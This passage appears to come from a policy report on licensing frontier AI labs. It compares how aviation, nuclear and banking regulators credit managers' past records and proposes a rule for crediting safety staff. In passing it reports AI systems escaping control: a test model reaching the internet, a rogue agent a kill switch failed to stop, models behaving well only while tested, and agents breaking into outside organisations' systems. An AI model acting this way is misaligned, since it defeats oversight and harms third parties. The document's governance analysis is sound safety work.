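All four must also hold the relevant pilot's or mechanic's certificate. The director of safety is missing from the table because the rules set no number of years for that post. Like the other four, the director of safety must be "qualified through training, experience, and expertise". It is fairly easy to count someone's years in a cockpit, but much harder to say how many years in which jobs would make someone good at overseeing safety. A licensing body for AI would have the same difficulty setting experience requirements for nearly every post it cared about.

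At an airline's request, the FAA may let it appoint someone without the required years if that person has comparable experience and can do the job. The FAA may withdraw this permission at any time. It can also approve fewer or different management posts for a simple operation. Most smaller operators, which fly under Part 135, need only a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance.

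The FAA requires more than good managers. The airline needs suitable equipment, a safety management system and a manual that sets out the authority of each of the five managers. It must also pass proving tests, in which it operates its aircraft under the normal rules before carrying paying passengers. These tests let the FAA see how the managers and staff work together, which résumés can't show.

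If one of the five leaves, the airline must tell the FAA within 10 days. FAA guidance asks the airline to name the vacant post and explain how it will fill the vacancy. The requirement applies to the post, so an airline that loses an excellent chief pilot can replace them with an adequate one.

The FAA can refuse an applicant because of a manager's past, but it has to establish that person's part in what happened. For example, it can refuse if a proposed manager held a similar post at an operator that has lost or is losing its certificate, and "materially contributed" to the reasons for the loss. The same applies to a controlling owner.

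### What makes a reactor owner technically qualified

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor only if it finds the applicant technically qualified. Its regulations set no minimum for the combined years of experience of a company's staff. A company applying to build a reactor must describe its technical qualifications, its quality assurance programme and a preliminary plan for its organisation, training and operations. When it later applies to run the reactor, it must describe the actual organisation, including who is responsible for what and the qualifications each post requires.

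Some of the experience requirements come from industry standards. A 1971 standard calls for a plant manager to have 10 years of responsible power plant experience, at least three of them in nuclear power. Academic training can replace up to four of the other seven years, but none of the three nuclear years.

The NRC decided in 1980 that a company new to nuclear power can't rely on hired experience alone and must understand the work well enough to supervise it. Houston Lighting & Power had relied heavily on its contractor, Brown & Root, while building its first nuclear plant in Texas in the 1970s. After inspectors found serious problems with quality control, the NRC ruled that a company's abdication of either responsibility or knowledge could be reason enough to refuse it a licence.

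Kairos Power had never run a reactor when it applied in 2021 to build Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its founders came from reactor research at the University of California, Berkeley. The NRC issued a construction permit in December 2023, having found Kairos technically qualified without any operating record. The NRC could give the staff's past work substantial weight because the permit allowed Kairos to build the reactor but not to run it. The engineers' experience was directly relevant to design and construction, and Kairos could leave the final details of the operating organisation, training and procedures for a second application.

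Holtec, by contrast, had never operated a power reactor when it bought Palisades, an old nuclear plant in Michigan, in 2022. It had made storage casks for spent nuclear fuel and dismantled closed plants. The previous owner, Entergy, had just shut Palisades down, and Holtec then decided to restart it. Holtec kept some of the plant's workers, recruited others with operating experience, and proposed to restore the procedures and licence requirements largely as they had been before the shutdown. In July 2025 the NRC approved the transfer of operating authority to a Holtec company called Palisades Energy. Holtec still had to finish repairs and pass inspections before it could start the reactor.

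Holtec's staff could return to Palisades, where many of them knew the plant and its procedures, much like surgeons operating at their usual hospital. Kairos's engineers had to create everything for a new kind of reactor. Experience is probably worth more at a familiar plant, although returning staff may bring back its bad habits. The NRC had lowered Palisades' performance rating in 2012 after equipment failures and staff mistakes.

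The NRC is most exacting about control room operators, whom it examines and licenses individually. An operator's licence covers a particular plant and ends when the operator leaves the company, so someone who has safely run one reactor for 20 years needs a new licence to run another. The NRC can waive the examination for a person who has extensive experience at a comparable plant within the past two years, did that job safely and has learned the new plant's procedures. These requirements come close to a formal, cautious rule on how far an operator's record counts at a new plant.

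### Senior managers at British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with the banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that senior bankers escaped responsibility for scandals by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the regime, regulators must approve a person before he or she takes a job such as chief executive or head of risk. The firm's application includes a statement of what that person will be responsible for, which makes it harder for him or her to claim later that something was a colleague's job.

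The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority share the work of judging candidates on their honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Neither requires a fixed number of years of experience. The firm must first assess the candidate and conclude that he or she is suitable, so it shares the blame for a bad choice.

Approval covers one person in one job at one firm. A head of risk who moves to another bank needs a new approval there, because someone who was competent at a small lender might not be competent at an investment bank. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, an unapproved colleague can normally cover the job for up to 12 weeks. Firms had found this too short, so in July 2025 the regulators proposed letting the colleague stay on while they considered an application made within the 12 weeks.

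References are the most useful part of the regime for judging someone's past. A firm that hires a senior manager must ask every employer from the previous six years for a reference. Employers within the regime must reply on a standard form that covers breaches of the conduct rules, disciplinary action and any finding that the person was unfit for a role. They must disclose serious misconduct however old it is. If a former employer later discovers something that would have changed its reference, it generally has to send a correction to the person's current employer. Former employers also may not sign agreements that limit what they can disclose, so a banker cannot agree to resign in return for a reference that leaves out misconduct.

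The system depends on a candidate's earlier employers being covered by the regime. Regulators cannot make a technology company or a foreign bank fill in the form, so a candidate from one of these may arrive with little more than confirmation of their job title and dates of employment.

Some American evidence supports the attention to misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied financial advisers, whose complaints and disciplinary findings appear in a public register. They found in 2019 that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as average to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but many found work at other firms in the industry. This is stronger evidence than the surgeons' death rates that a person's record carries over to a new employer, perhaps because cheating a client depends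 less on colleagues and equipment than a heart operation does.

A new British bank also needs capital, a credible business plan and working controls. It can choose to open with restrictions for up to a year while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. During that time it may hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits. Like the 22-aircraft limit on Breeze, this cap reduces the damage if the regulators have misjudged the managers.

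| Regulator | What counts from a person's past | How far back | What else the applicant needs | When the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Relevant experience, safety violations and fraud | The whole career for jobs, 10 years for fraud and similar charges | Money for start-up costs and three months of operations | The airline reports major changes, and the Department may review its fitness |
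| FAA | Certificates and years in similar work | Often 3 years within the past 6 | Equipment, a manual, a safety management system and proving tests | The airline reports the vacancy within 10 days |
| NRC | Qualifications for the post, and an examination for operators | 2 years for an operator who wants the examination waived | A safe design, quality assurance, training and money | An operator's licence ends |
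| UK financial regulators | Honesty, competence and financial soundness | 6 years for references, with no limit for serious misconduct | Capital, a business plan and working controls | The approval ends, and a colleague can cover for up to 12 weeks |

### Colgan Air and the pilot who failed his tests

All these rules assume that the regulator or employer can find out what someone did. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air flight from Newark stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and a man in the house. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning, pulling back on the controls when he should have lowered the nose.

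When the captain applied to Colgan in 2005, he mentioned one failed flight test but left out two others. A 1996 law required airlines to ask a pilot's previous airlines for five years of records. But he had failed these tests while qualifying for his certificates, so the results were in the FAA's files and the law did not require Colgan to ask for them. Colgan could have obtained them with his permission but did not.

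The missing results did not cause the crash by themselves. Plenty of competent pilots have failed a test. This pilot also had trouble with some of his checks after Colgan hired him, and the airline had no adequate system for giving extra attention to pilots who struggled in training. If someone at Colgan had read a full file and acted on it, the airline might have rejected him or trained him better.

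Congress ordered the FAA in 2010 to build a central database. The FAA issued the final rule for the Pilot Records Database in 2021, but airlines had to keep using the old system of requests until September 2024, more than 15 years after the crash. An airline must now check the database before it lets a new pilot fly. The records include failed tests, training results, disciplinary action, drug and alcohol violations and the reasons a pilot left an earlier job. Pilots must consent before an airline can see their records, and they can request corrections.

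Congress also raised the flying experience required of new airline co-pilots, in most cases to 1,500 hours. Both Colgan pilots had more than that. The captain's hours were a poor guide to how he would react to a stall warning, and his test results might have been a better one.

A database also contains whatever employers choose to enter. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a charter operator in Houston, alleging that its managers had falsified the training records of at least 10 pilots over five years. If the allegation is true, another airline that checked those records would have seen tests that never took place. Someone has to periodically compare the entries with other evidence, such as flight logs.

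### Checking an AI researcher's history

Nobody keeps a central file on people who build AI models, so a licensing body would have to assemble one from several kinds of evidence, most of it produced for other purposes.

Published papers are the easiest evidence to find. They can show that someone knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities or has thought hard about how oversight might fail. They reveal much less about how that person behaves when a release is due, and readers may not be able to tell who did what on a paper with dozens of authors. Good safety work may also never be published, because a security engineer who stops an intrusion rarely writes about it.

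The documents that labs publish with their models can help establish who worked on them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 groups its contributors by the work they did, including evaluation and deployment, while other system cards name only the company. A licensing body could use the GPT-4 list to check a founder's claim to have worked on that model's safety tests. But the list doesn't distinguish a person who argued for more testing and lost from colleagues who wanted to skip the tests.

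Court testimony, such as Murati's account of the safety board review, is better evidence of conduct because witnesses give it under oath and the other side's lawyers can challenge it. But a licensing body that relied on testimony would know almost nothing about anyone except a few people at OpenAI.

References could fill many of these gaps. A former manager could explain whether the founder reported problems promptly, and a member of the founder's old team might know whether people were afraid to bring bad news. But the founder's old lab may now be a competitor that would benefit if the new lab were refused a licence. It may also praise a difficult person warmly because it is glad they left. A licensing body should ask for specific events and dates, and speak to at least one person whom the founder didn't suggest.

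The best evidence is in the source lab's internal records, such as incident reports, minutes of release meetings and messages in which someone asked for a delay. The founder usually has no right to copy them. Unless the law let the licensing body demand these records, it would have to rely on the goodwill of the source lab, which might have to reveal its own failures to help a rival.

Confidentiality agreements are a more reasonable obstacle. A lab has good reason to protect its training methods, and publishing the details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But a licensing body rarely needs those details to judge a person. It could learn that a founder reported a flaw the same day they discovered it and had the server shut down by evening, without learning how the flaw worked. The source lab could remove the technical material, and the licensing body could read the rest in private.

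Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend, because they can suppress the criticism that a licensing body needs. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it would release former employees from these agreements unless the promise was mutual, meaning the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. A mutual agreement could still stop a founder and their former lab from describing each other's failures, and senior people are presumably the most likely to have negotiated one.

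California's S.B. 53 removes some of these barriers. It forbids frontier developers to stop staff who handle serious safety risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Because the protection is aimed at warnings, it might not cover a former colleague who wanted to tell a licensing body that a founder had been careless three years ago, at a lab where nothing is wrong today.

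Many American employers also confirm only dates and job titles, even when no agreement prevents them from saying more, because their lawyers worry that a former employee will sue. British banks had similar worries before the regulators made full references compulsory and told them what to include.

Even if a law removed all these obstacles, AI would still lack anything like a flight test. Airlines can compare pilots because the FAA sets the standard for a pass. One AI lab might count any unexpected network connection as an "incident", while another might count only cases where a model has caused damage. A shared database could therefore list three incidents each for two founders with very different histories.

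### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

Judging whole organisations might avoid the difficulty of checking individuals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried it. The FDA normally reviews a medical device before sale, but software companies may update their products every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme called Pre-Cert to test whether it could assess a company's general quality and then review its products more lightly.

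More than 100 companies volunteered and the FDA chose nine. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, as well as small companies such as Pear Therapeutics and the non-profit Tidepool. The FDA planned to appraise each organisation on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. A company that did well could sell some low-risk software without a prior review and get a faster review of riskier products. In return, the company would collect data on how its software performed in use and share it with the FDA.

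Under the plan, an organisation with good processes but little history in medical software could qualify for the lower of two levels of certification, which would excuse fewer of its products from review. Companies with an established record in the field could reach the higher level. Apple or Samsung might therefore have started at the lower level despite their size, because most of their experience was with consumer products.

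The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without creating a permanent programme. Its main difficulty was that the law required it to judge devices and gave it no general power to excuse a product from the usual requirements because its maker was good. It had to test the idea within its existing procedures, so participating companies still had to meet those requirements for each product. Few suitable products came through during the pilot, so the FDA had little evidence on whether its appraisals predicted anything. It concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

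In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues questioned the FDA's legal authority and how it would measure something as vague as a culture of excellence. The FDA never properly answered the question about measurement in its pilot. To do so, it would have had to appraise many companies, let them sell their software, and then check whether those with high scores had fewer failures than those with low scores.

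An organisation's quality can also change after the appraisal. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended, and sold its products. If Pear had held a lasting certificate, the FDA would have had to decide whether the buyers, who had neither Pear's staff nor its procedures, could use it.

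## A rule for giving partial credit

A body that licenses AI labs can limit each credit to one person's work on one safety task and end the credit when that person leaves. This keeps a lab from staying approved because of people who no longer work there.

The rule proposed below combines research on how much performance carries over between employers with provisions that aviation, nuclear and banking regulators already apply. No regulator appears to use the rule itself. Its numbers are judgements, and a licensing body should revise them after watching some licensed labs for a few years.

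1. Name the safety task.
2. Document what the person did on it.
3. Check that the person has matching authority at the new lab.
4. Check that the lab has the staff and procedures the task needs.
5. Set the credit, its limit and its expiry date.

A claim has to pass the first four steps to earn anything.

### Working through the steps

Suppose a new lab hires an engineer who handled incidents at a source lab. One night she noticed that a model under test had reached the internet, cut off the server within three hours, and wrote the incident report. The new lab wants credit for her experience.

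The lab first names the task. A licensing body might keep a list of five tasks: testing models for dangerous abilities, supervising models during training and tests, securing the weights, deciding whether to release a model, and responding to incidents. The engineer's claim is about responding to incidents. "Ten years in AI safety" would be too vague for examiners to compare with anything the lab has to do. The lab's own work must also require the task. Someone who moderated a public chatbot has little to offer a lab that keeps its models in-house.

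Next, the lab documents what she did. A record earns full weight if it dates from the time of the work, names her, and has been confirmed by someone the applicant did not choose. Her incident report could qualify if the source lab let the examiners read it. Sworn testimony, a detailed reference, or a paper that states who did what earns half weight. A job title or a committee seat earns nothing. For example, Lilian Weng and John Schulman were among the first members of the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 to advise its board, but only the minutes could show what either of them argued for.

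People who object to a decision sometimes leave better evidence than people who sit on committees. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he had first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the lab's leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. A licensing body could read the proposal to see what remedy he wanted. That would help it assess a claim about release decisions, but would not show that he could contain a model.

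Technical work should count only if it ended within the past three years, because models and tools change quickly. A decision made under pressure, such as delaying a release, could count for six years, the period that references for British bankers normally cover.

The third step is about authority. The engineer's old lab let her cut off a server without asking anyone, so the new lab should give her written authority to do the same, including at night. She also needs the resources to use that authority. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained, among other things, that his team was short of computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do", Fast Company Middle East reported. Examiners should ask how much computing power a safety team has used. If the lab is too new to have such records, they can check again after three months.

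Executives may also take back a credited person's authority when it becomes inconvenient. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* cites an Axios report that employees of frontier labs feared their executives would choose profit over safety. The licence should require the lab to notify the licensing body before it narrows a credited person's powers, except in an emergency.

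If the credited person is the chief executive, the lab must also show that someone else can stop the work. At Thinking Machines, for example, someone has to be able to overrule Mira Murati.

For the fourth step, the engineer's lab would need monitoring that covers its internal tests, trained deputies, and a procedure that works while she is asleep. The examiners should watch the staff stop a small run, because a written right to stop one is of little use if the control doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, in his essay on leaving OpenAI, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

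Outside researchers could supply some of this proof. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, and OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. But METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A licensing body that relied on such a report would need to see the unredacted version.

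### How much credit, and for how long

Suppose examiners spend 20 working days reviewing each of the five tasks. They spend 12 of those days gathering proof by reading logs, trying to break into the lab's systems and running drills. They spend the other eight interviewing the people responsible and reviewing the design of the procedures. Credit can remove up to four of those eight days but none of the 12, so it can shorten the review of a task by at most a fifth.

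The engineer's incident report has full weight, so it saves four days. A colleague's half-weight record of testing models for dangerous abilities would save two more, bringing the whole review to 94 days. Two people who claim the same task share one limit, and two people who worked on the same incident cannot both use it as independent evidence.

Directing the examiners' questions may be more useful than saving them days of work. They could ask the engineer which alarms her old lab relied on, which of them the new lab lacks, and what went wrong during those three hours. They could then spend the days saved on tasks that nobody at the lab has done before. The licensing body could also use the result to decide how long a probationary licence should last.

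Credit can't replace proof of working procedures, security or incident response. If the staff fail the drill, the lab fails on incident response, even if the engineer is the best in the industry. Likewise, a founder's reputation can't make up for a server that the examiners broke into.

The credit ends after 12 months or when the lab completes its first frontier training run, whichever comes first. By then the lab should have its own records of alerts, tests and disagreements for the examiners to read.

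The one-fifth limit applies only to evidence in the lab's favour. If the documents show that a founder hid a safety problem from her board, the licensing body may extend the review or refuse the licence. It should hear her side first, and it should have no time limit for misconduct that serious.

### The same test for a parent

A parent can earn credit on a task if it has signed a binding commitment, its systems are already in use at the lab, and it has the power to stop the lab's work.

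A commitment binds the parent only if it lasts as long as the licence and the parent can't withdraw it when the lab delays a release. Systems are in use if the lab's own machines appear in the monitoring logs, including those that run unreleased models. The power to stop work must belong to someone other than the lab's chief executive, so Elon Musk could not exercise it over xAI on behalf of SpaceX. As with the engineer, the examiners should see the parent's staff use this power on a small run.

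Suppose a parent runs the security department that protects a lab's weights and meets all three conditions. The examiners could save up to four days on that task. If the lab also claims credit for a founder who used to run security elsewhere, the limit for both credits together is still four days. The parent's credit ends if it sells the lab or lets the service agreement lapse.

The same test applies to investors, but most would fail it because they own shares without running anything at the lab. An investor would deserve as much credit on security as a parent if it had contracted for a security audit, sent its own engineers to carry it out, and could halt training until the lab fixed the faults.

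### When credited people leave

The licence should list each credited person as a key person, along with their post and task. The conditions attached to these names stop a lab from getting a shorter review because of a famous engineer and then losing her the following month.

The lab would have to report a departure within 10 days, as American airlines do, or the same day if nobody still on duty could stop a run. Long sick leave and reassignment should also count as departures, since a safety chief who moves to product work no longer does the job that earned the credit.

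A dismissal notice alone is not enough evidence for deciding credit. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after suspecting them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had warned internally about designs that could make models harder to understand.

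A licensing body could not tell from a one-line departure notice which account was right. The lab should have to give its reasons in writing, and the body should interview the dismissed person. The licence should also allow key people to share confidential information with the body, so that they don't risk dismissal by contacting it.

Credit for a task ends when the only credited person on it leaves. The examiners then do the days of review they had skipped, while a deputy covers the post for up to 12 weeks. If a third of the credited people leave within 12 months, the licensing body reviews every credited task again.

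For example, suppose Thinking Machines had received a licence in mid-2025 with credit for Murati, Schulman and Weng, the three founders with documented safety duties. Under this rule, the departure of Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz in January 2026 would not have prompted a review, although it was the bigger news story, but Weng's departure in July would have, because she was one of the three credited founders. That review would have come in the month the lab released its first model, when the examiners would most want to know who had taken over her work.

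The one-third trigger could be abused. Observer reports that Meta has hired away five of Thinking Machines' founding members. If departures could close a lab, a competitor could shut down its rival by making a few job offers, and a key person could threaten to resign to get a raise. The review should therefore leave the licence in force unless the lab has nobody who can do the job safely. A rival could still hire people away to force a review, but this would be expensive and would take up only a few days of the other lab's time.

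### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines under the rule

The table uses each lab's strongest available claim. For Safe Superintelligence (SSI), that is Ilya Sutskever's work on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. For Thinking Machines, it is Murati's insistence that OpenAI send a model to its safety board before release. "Unknown" means the public evidence does not show whether the lab meets the condition, so the lab might well meet it in private.

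| Condition | SSI: Sutskever on supervising models | Thinking Machines: Murati on release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lab's work requires the task | Met | Met |
| 2. Evidence shows what the person did | Unknown | Met, at half weight |
| 3. The person can act at the new lab | Met | Met |
| 3. Someone else can stop the chief executive | Unknown | Unmet, if a 2025 report still holds |
| 4. Named staff do the work | Unknown | Unknown since Weng left |
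| 4. The lab tests its own models | Unknown | Met |
| 4. A written rule sets out when to stop or delay | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Security and incident response work | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. Credit on public evidence | None | None |
| Parent test | No known parent, investors' rights unknown | No known parent, investors' rights unknown |

Public evidence does not show what Sutskever personally contributed to the Superalignment team's work, though OpenAI's internal records might. He left OpenAI in May 2024, so under the three-year limit, his technical work there would no longer count if SSI applied in June 2027 or later.

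SSI's secrecy makes the fourth step hard to judge from outside. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the lab, which then had about 20 employees, discouraged them from mentioning SSI on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. These measures suggest that SSI tries to protect its ideas, but they don't show whether it could keep a thief out of its servers or prevent a model from escaping.

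The lab may already have made a release decision that examiners could review. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quotes a Toronto researcher who said an anonymous, low-profile company had given him access to a model that knew everything he had written in 15 years. If that company was SSI, the lab could show what it tested before giving him access and who had the power to refuse it.

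Murati's claim does better at the second step because she testified under oath, and the safety board's minutes could raise it to full weight. The problem is at the third step. Observer reports that she said in June that "the structure of governance in decision-making should not hinge on one person", and she described her lab's open approach as partly a response to what she had seen at OpenAI. But under the voting terms reported in 2025, she could outvote the rest of the board. She could settle the question by giving a safety committee the power to delay releases, without keeping the power to override it.

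Thinking Machines has tested its own models and named its outside testers, so it meets one part of the fourth step. Its model card for Inkling doesn't identify anyone responsible for safety or describe how the lab secures its systems or handles an incident. Security matters even at a lab that gives its weights away, because if a model were stolen before the tests were complete, the lab could no longer decide whether to release it. According to Axios, the lab was already training more powerful successors to Inkling in July.

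In August the lab also offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for safety work on open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants might produce useful research, but they don't count towards the fourth step because they don't give the lab a procedure of its own.

Schulman would be a weaker basis for credit than his reputation suggests, because much of his work on training models with human ratings is more than three years old. The newer evidence is Inkling, which examiners can test directly.

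So neither lab gets any credit for its founders on public evidence. Thinking Machines would still have the easier review, because it could hand over test results for two models. SSI could catch up quite quickly by sharing in confidence its staff list, test results and stopping rules with the examiners. If either lab then passed every step, the full-weight limit would still be four days on that task.

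### Objections and replies

Capable outsiders could fairly complain that the rule favours insiders. People who worked at OpenAI can cite incident reports, former managers and court testimony. An engineer from a university, a small company or a foreign lab may have none of these. The rule partly addresses this by basing credit on tasks instead of employers, so someone who protected a bank's servers could earn credit for securing a lab's weights. A lab with no credited people also gets an ordinary review, with no penalty.

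But insiders would still find it easier to produce the documents. To make up for this, the licensing body could let anyone earn the same four days by doing the task under supervision. An outsider might spend a day investigating a simulated breach while examiners watched. Supervision would take some of the body's time, but it would provide better evidence than many references.

A lab might also hire well-known people for show. Turner told NDTV that "just because someone's famous doesn't mean they know what they're talking about here". He meant famous people's forecasts about AI, but the remark applies equally to hiring. The rule gives no credit for fame, and a celebrity adviser who comes in one day a week would fail the authority step. A determined lab could pass that step for a while by giving its adviser an impressive contract and then ignoring her. The examiners' best defence would be to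 ask her privately, after a few months, for one example of a decision she had changed. If nothing had come up for her to decide, they could run another drill.

The worry that credit would draw safety staff away from established labs is more serious than the small number of days suggests. The lab in the first section spends $1.5 billion a year, or about $6 million per working day. If it could do no work until it had its licence, saving six days would be worth about $36 million. A lab would rarely be fully idle, but even a tenth of that would pay for a very large signing bonus.

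Staff were leaving before anyone offered such credit. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months, according to Fortune. Some moves may improve safety overall, if a person whom one lab ignored gets real authority at another. Still, a regulator shouldn't add to the incentive for such moves without a good reason. It could keep the decision date fixed and have examiners use the days saved to review the lab's weaker tasks. The lab would get a better-directed review but not an earlier licence, and would have much less reason to bid for well-known staff.

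Robinson's criticism raises doubts about the kind of experience the rule rewards. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its preparedness framework. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* adds that he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with new models. Few people would have a stronger claim to credit under the second step, yet he thinks AI companies lack the knowledge they most need.

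He wants them to learn from people in nuclear power and aviation because the work now requires "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He also thinks the moment calls for "humility that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence" (Tom's Hardware), a description that would fit many founders.

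The rule is compatible with much of this. A nuclear plant shift supervisor who has run emergency drills could get full credit for incident response, while a founder who had only watched OpenAI improvise would get none. But some tasks have no close equivalent in a power plant. According to Engadget, Robinson himself warns that models may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Reactor operators have no experience with equipment that does this, so a lab would benefit from pairing the supervisor with someone who has tested such models.

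Robinson's point about culture is harder to fit into the rule. He argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, and OpenAI answers that it already pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. A five-step rule cannot measure whether staff will speak up when a launch is close. Drills and interviews with junior staff help somewhat, but a lab can rehearse for both, so a founder gets no credit under the rule for claiming to have brought a good safety culture with her.

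Some critics would instead object that a rule this strict wastes information and protects incumbents. Refusing all credit would waste some information, since a founder's documented work can raise the odds that a lab meets the standard. A complete ban on past records would also require examiners to ignore a founder's misconduct, which would be even more foolish.

The effect on competition depends mostly on the rest of the review. In the example, credit could save a new lab at most 20 of the 100 days, and the lab would still face the 60 days of proof whatever the licensing body decided about its founders. Those 60 days are a burden for a small company, while OpenAI or Google can assign a whole department to them. The licensing body could reduce the burden by publishing its drills in advance, lending small labs test equipment and setting a deadline for its own decision.

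The rule should also require the same proof from established labs. OpenAI had years of experience when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not notice for months that its models had got into three organisations' systems. If incumbents could renew their licences on reputation while newcomers had to pass a drill, the newcomers could reasonably call the rule unfair.
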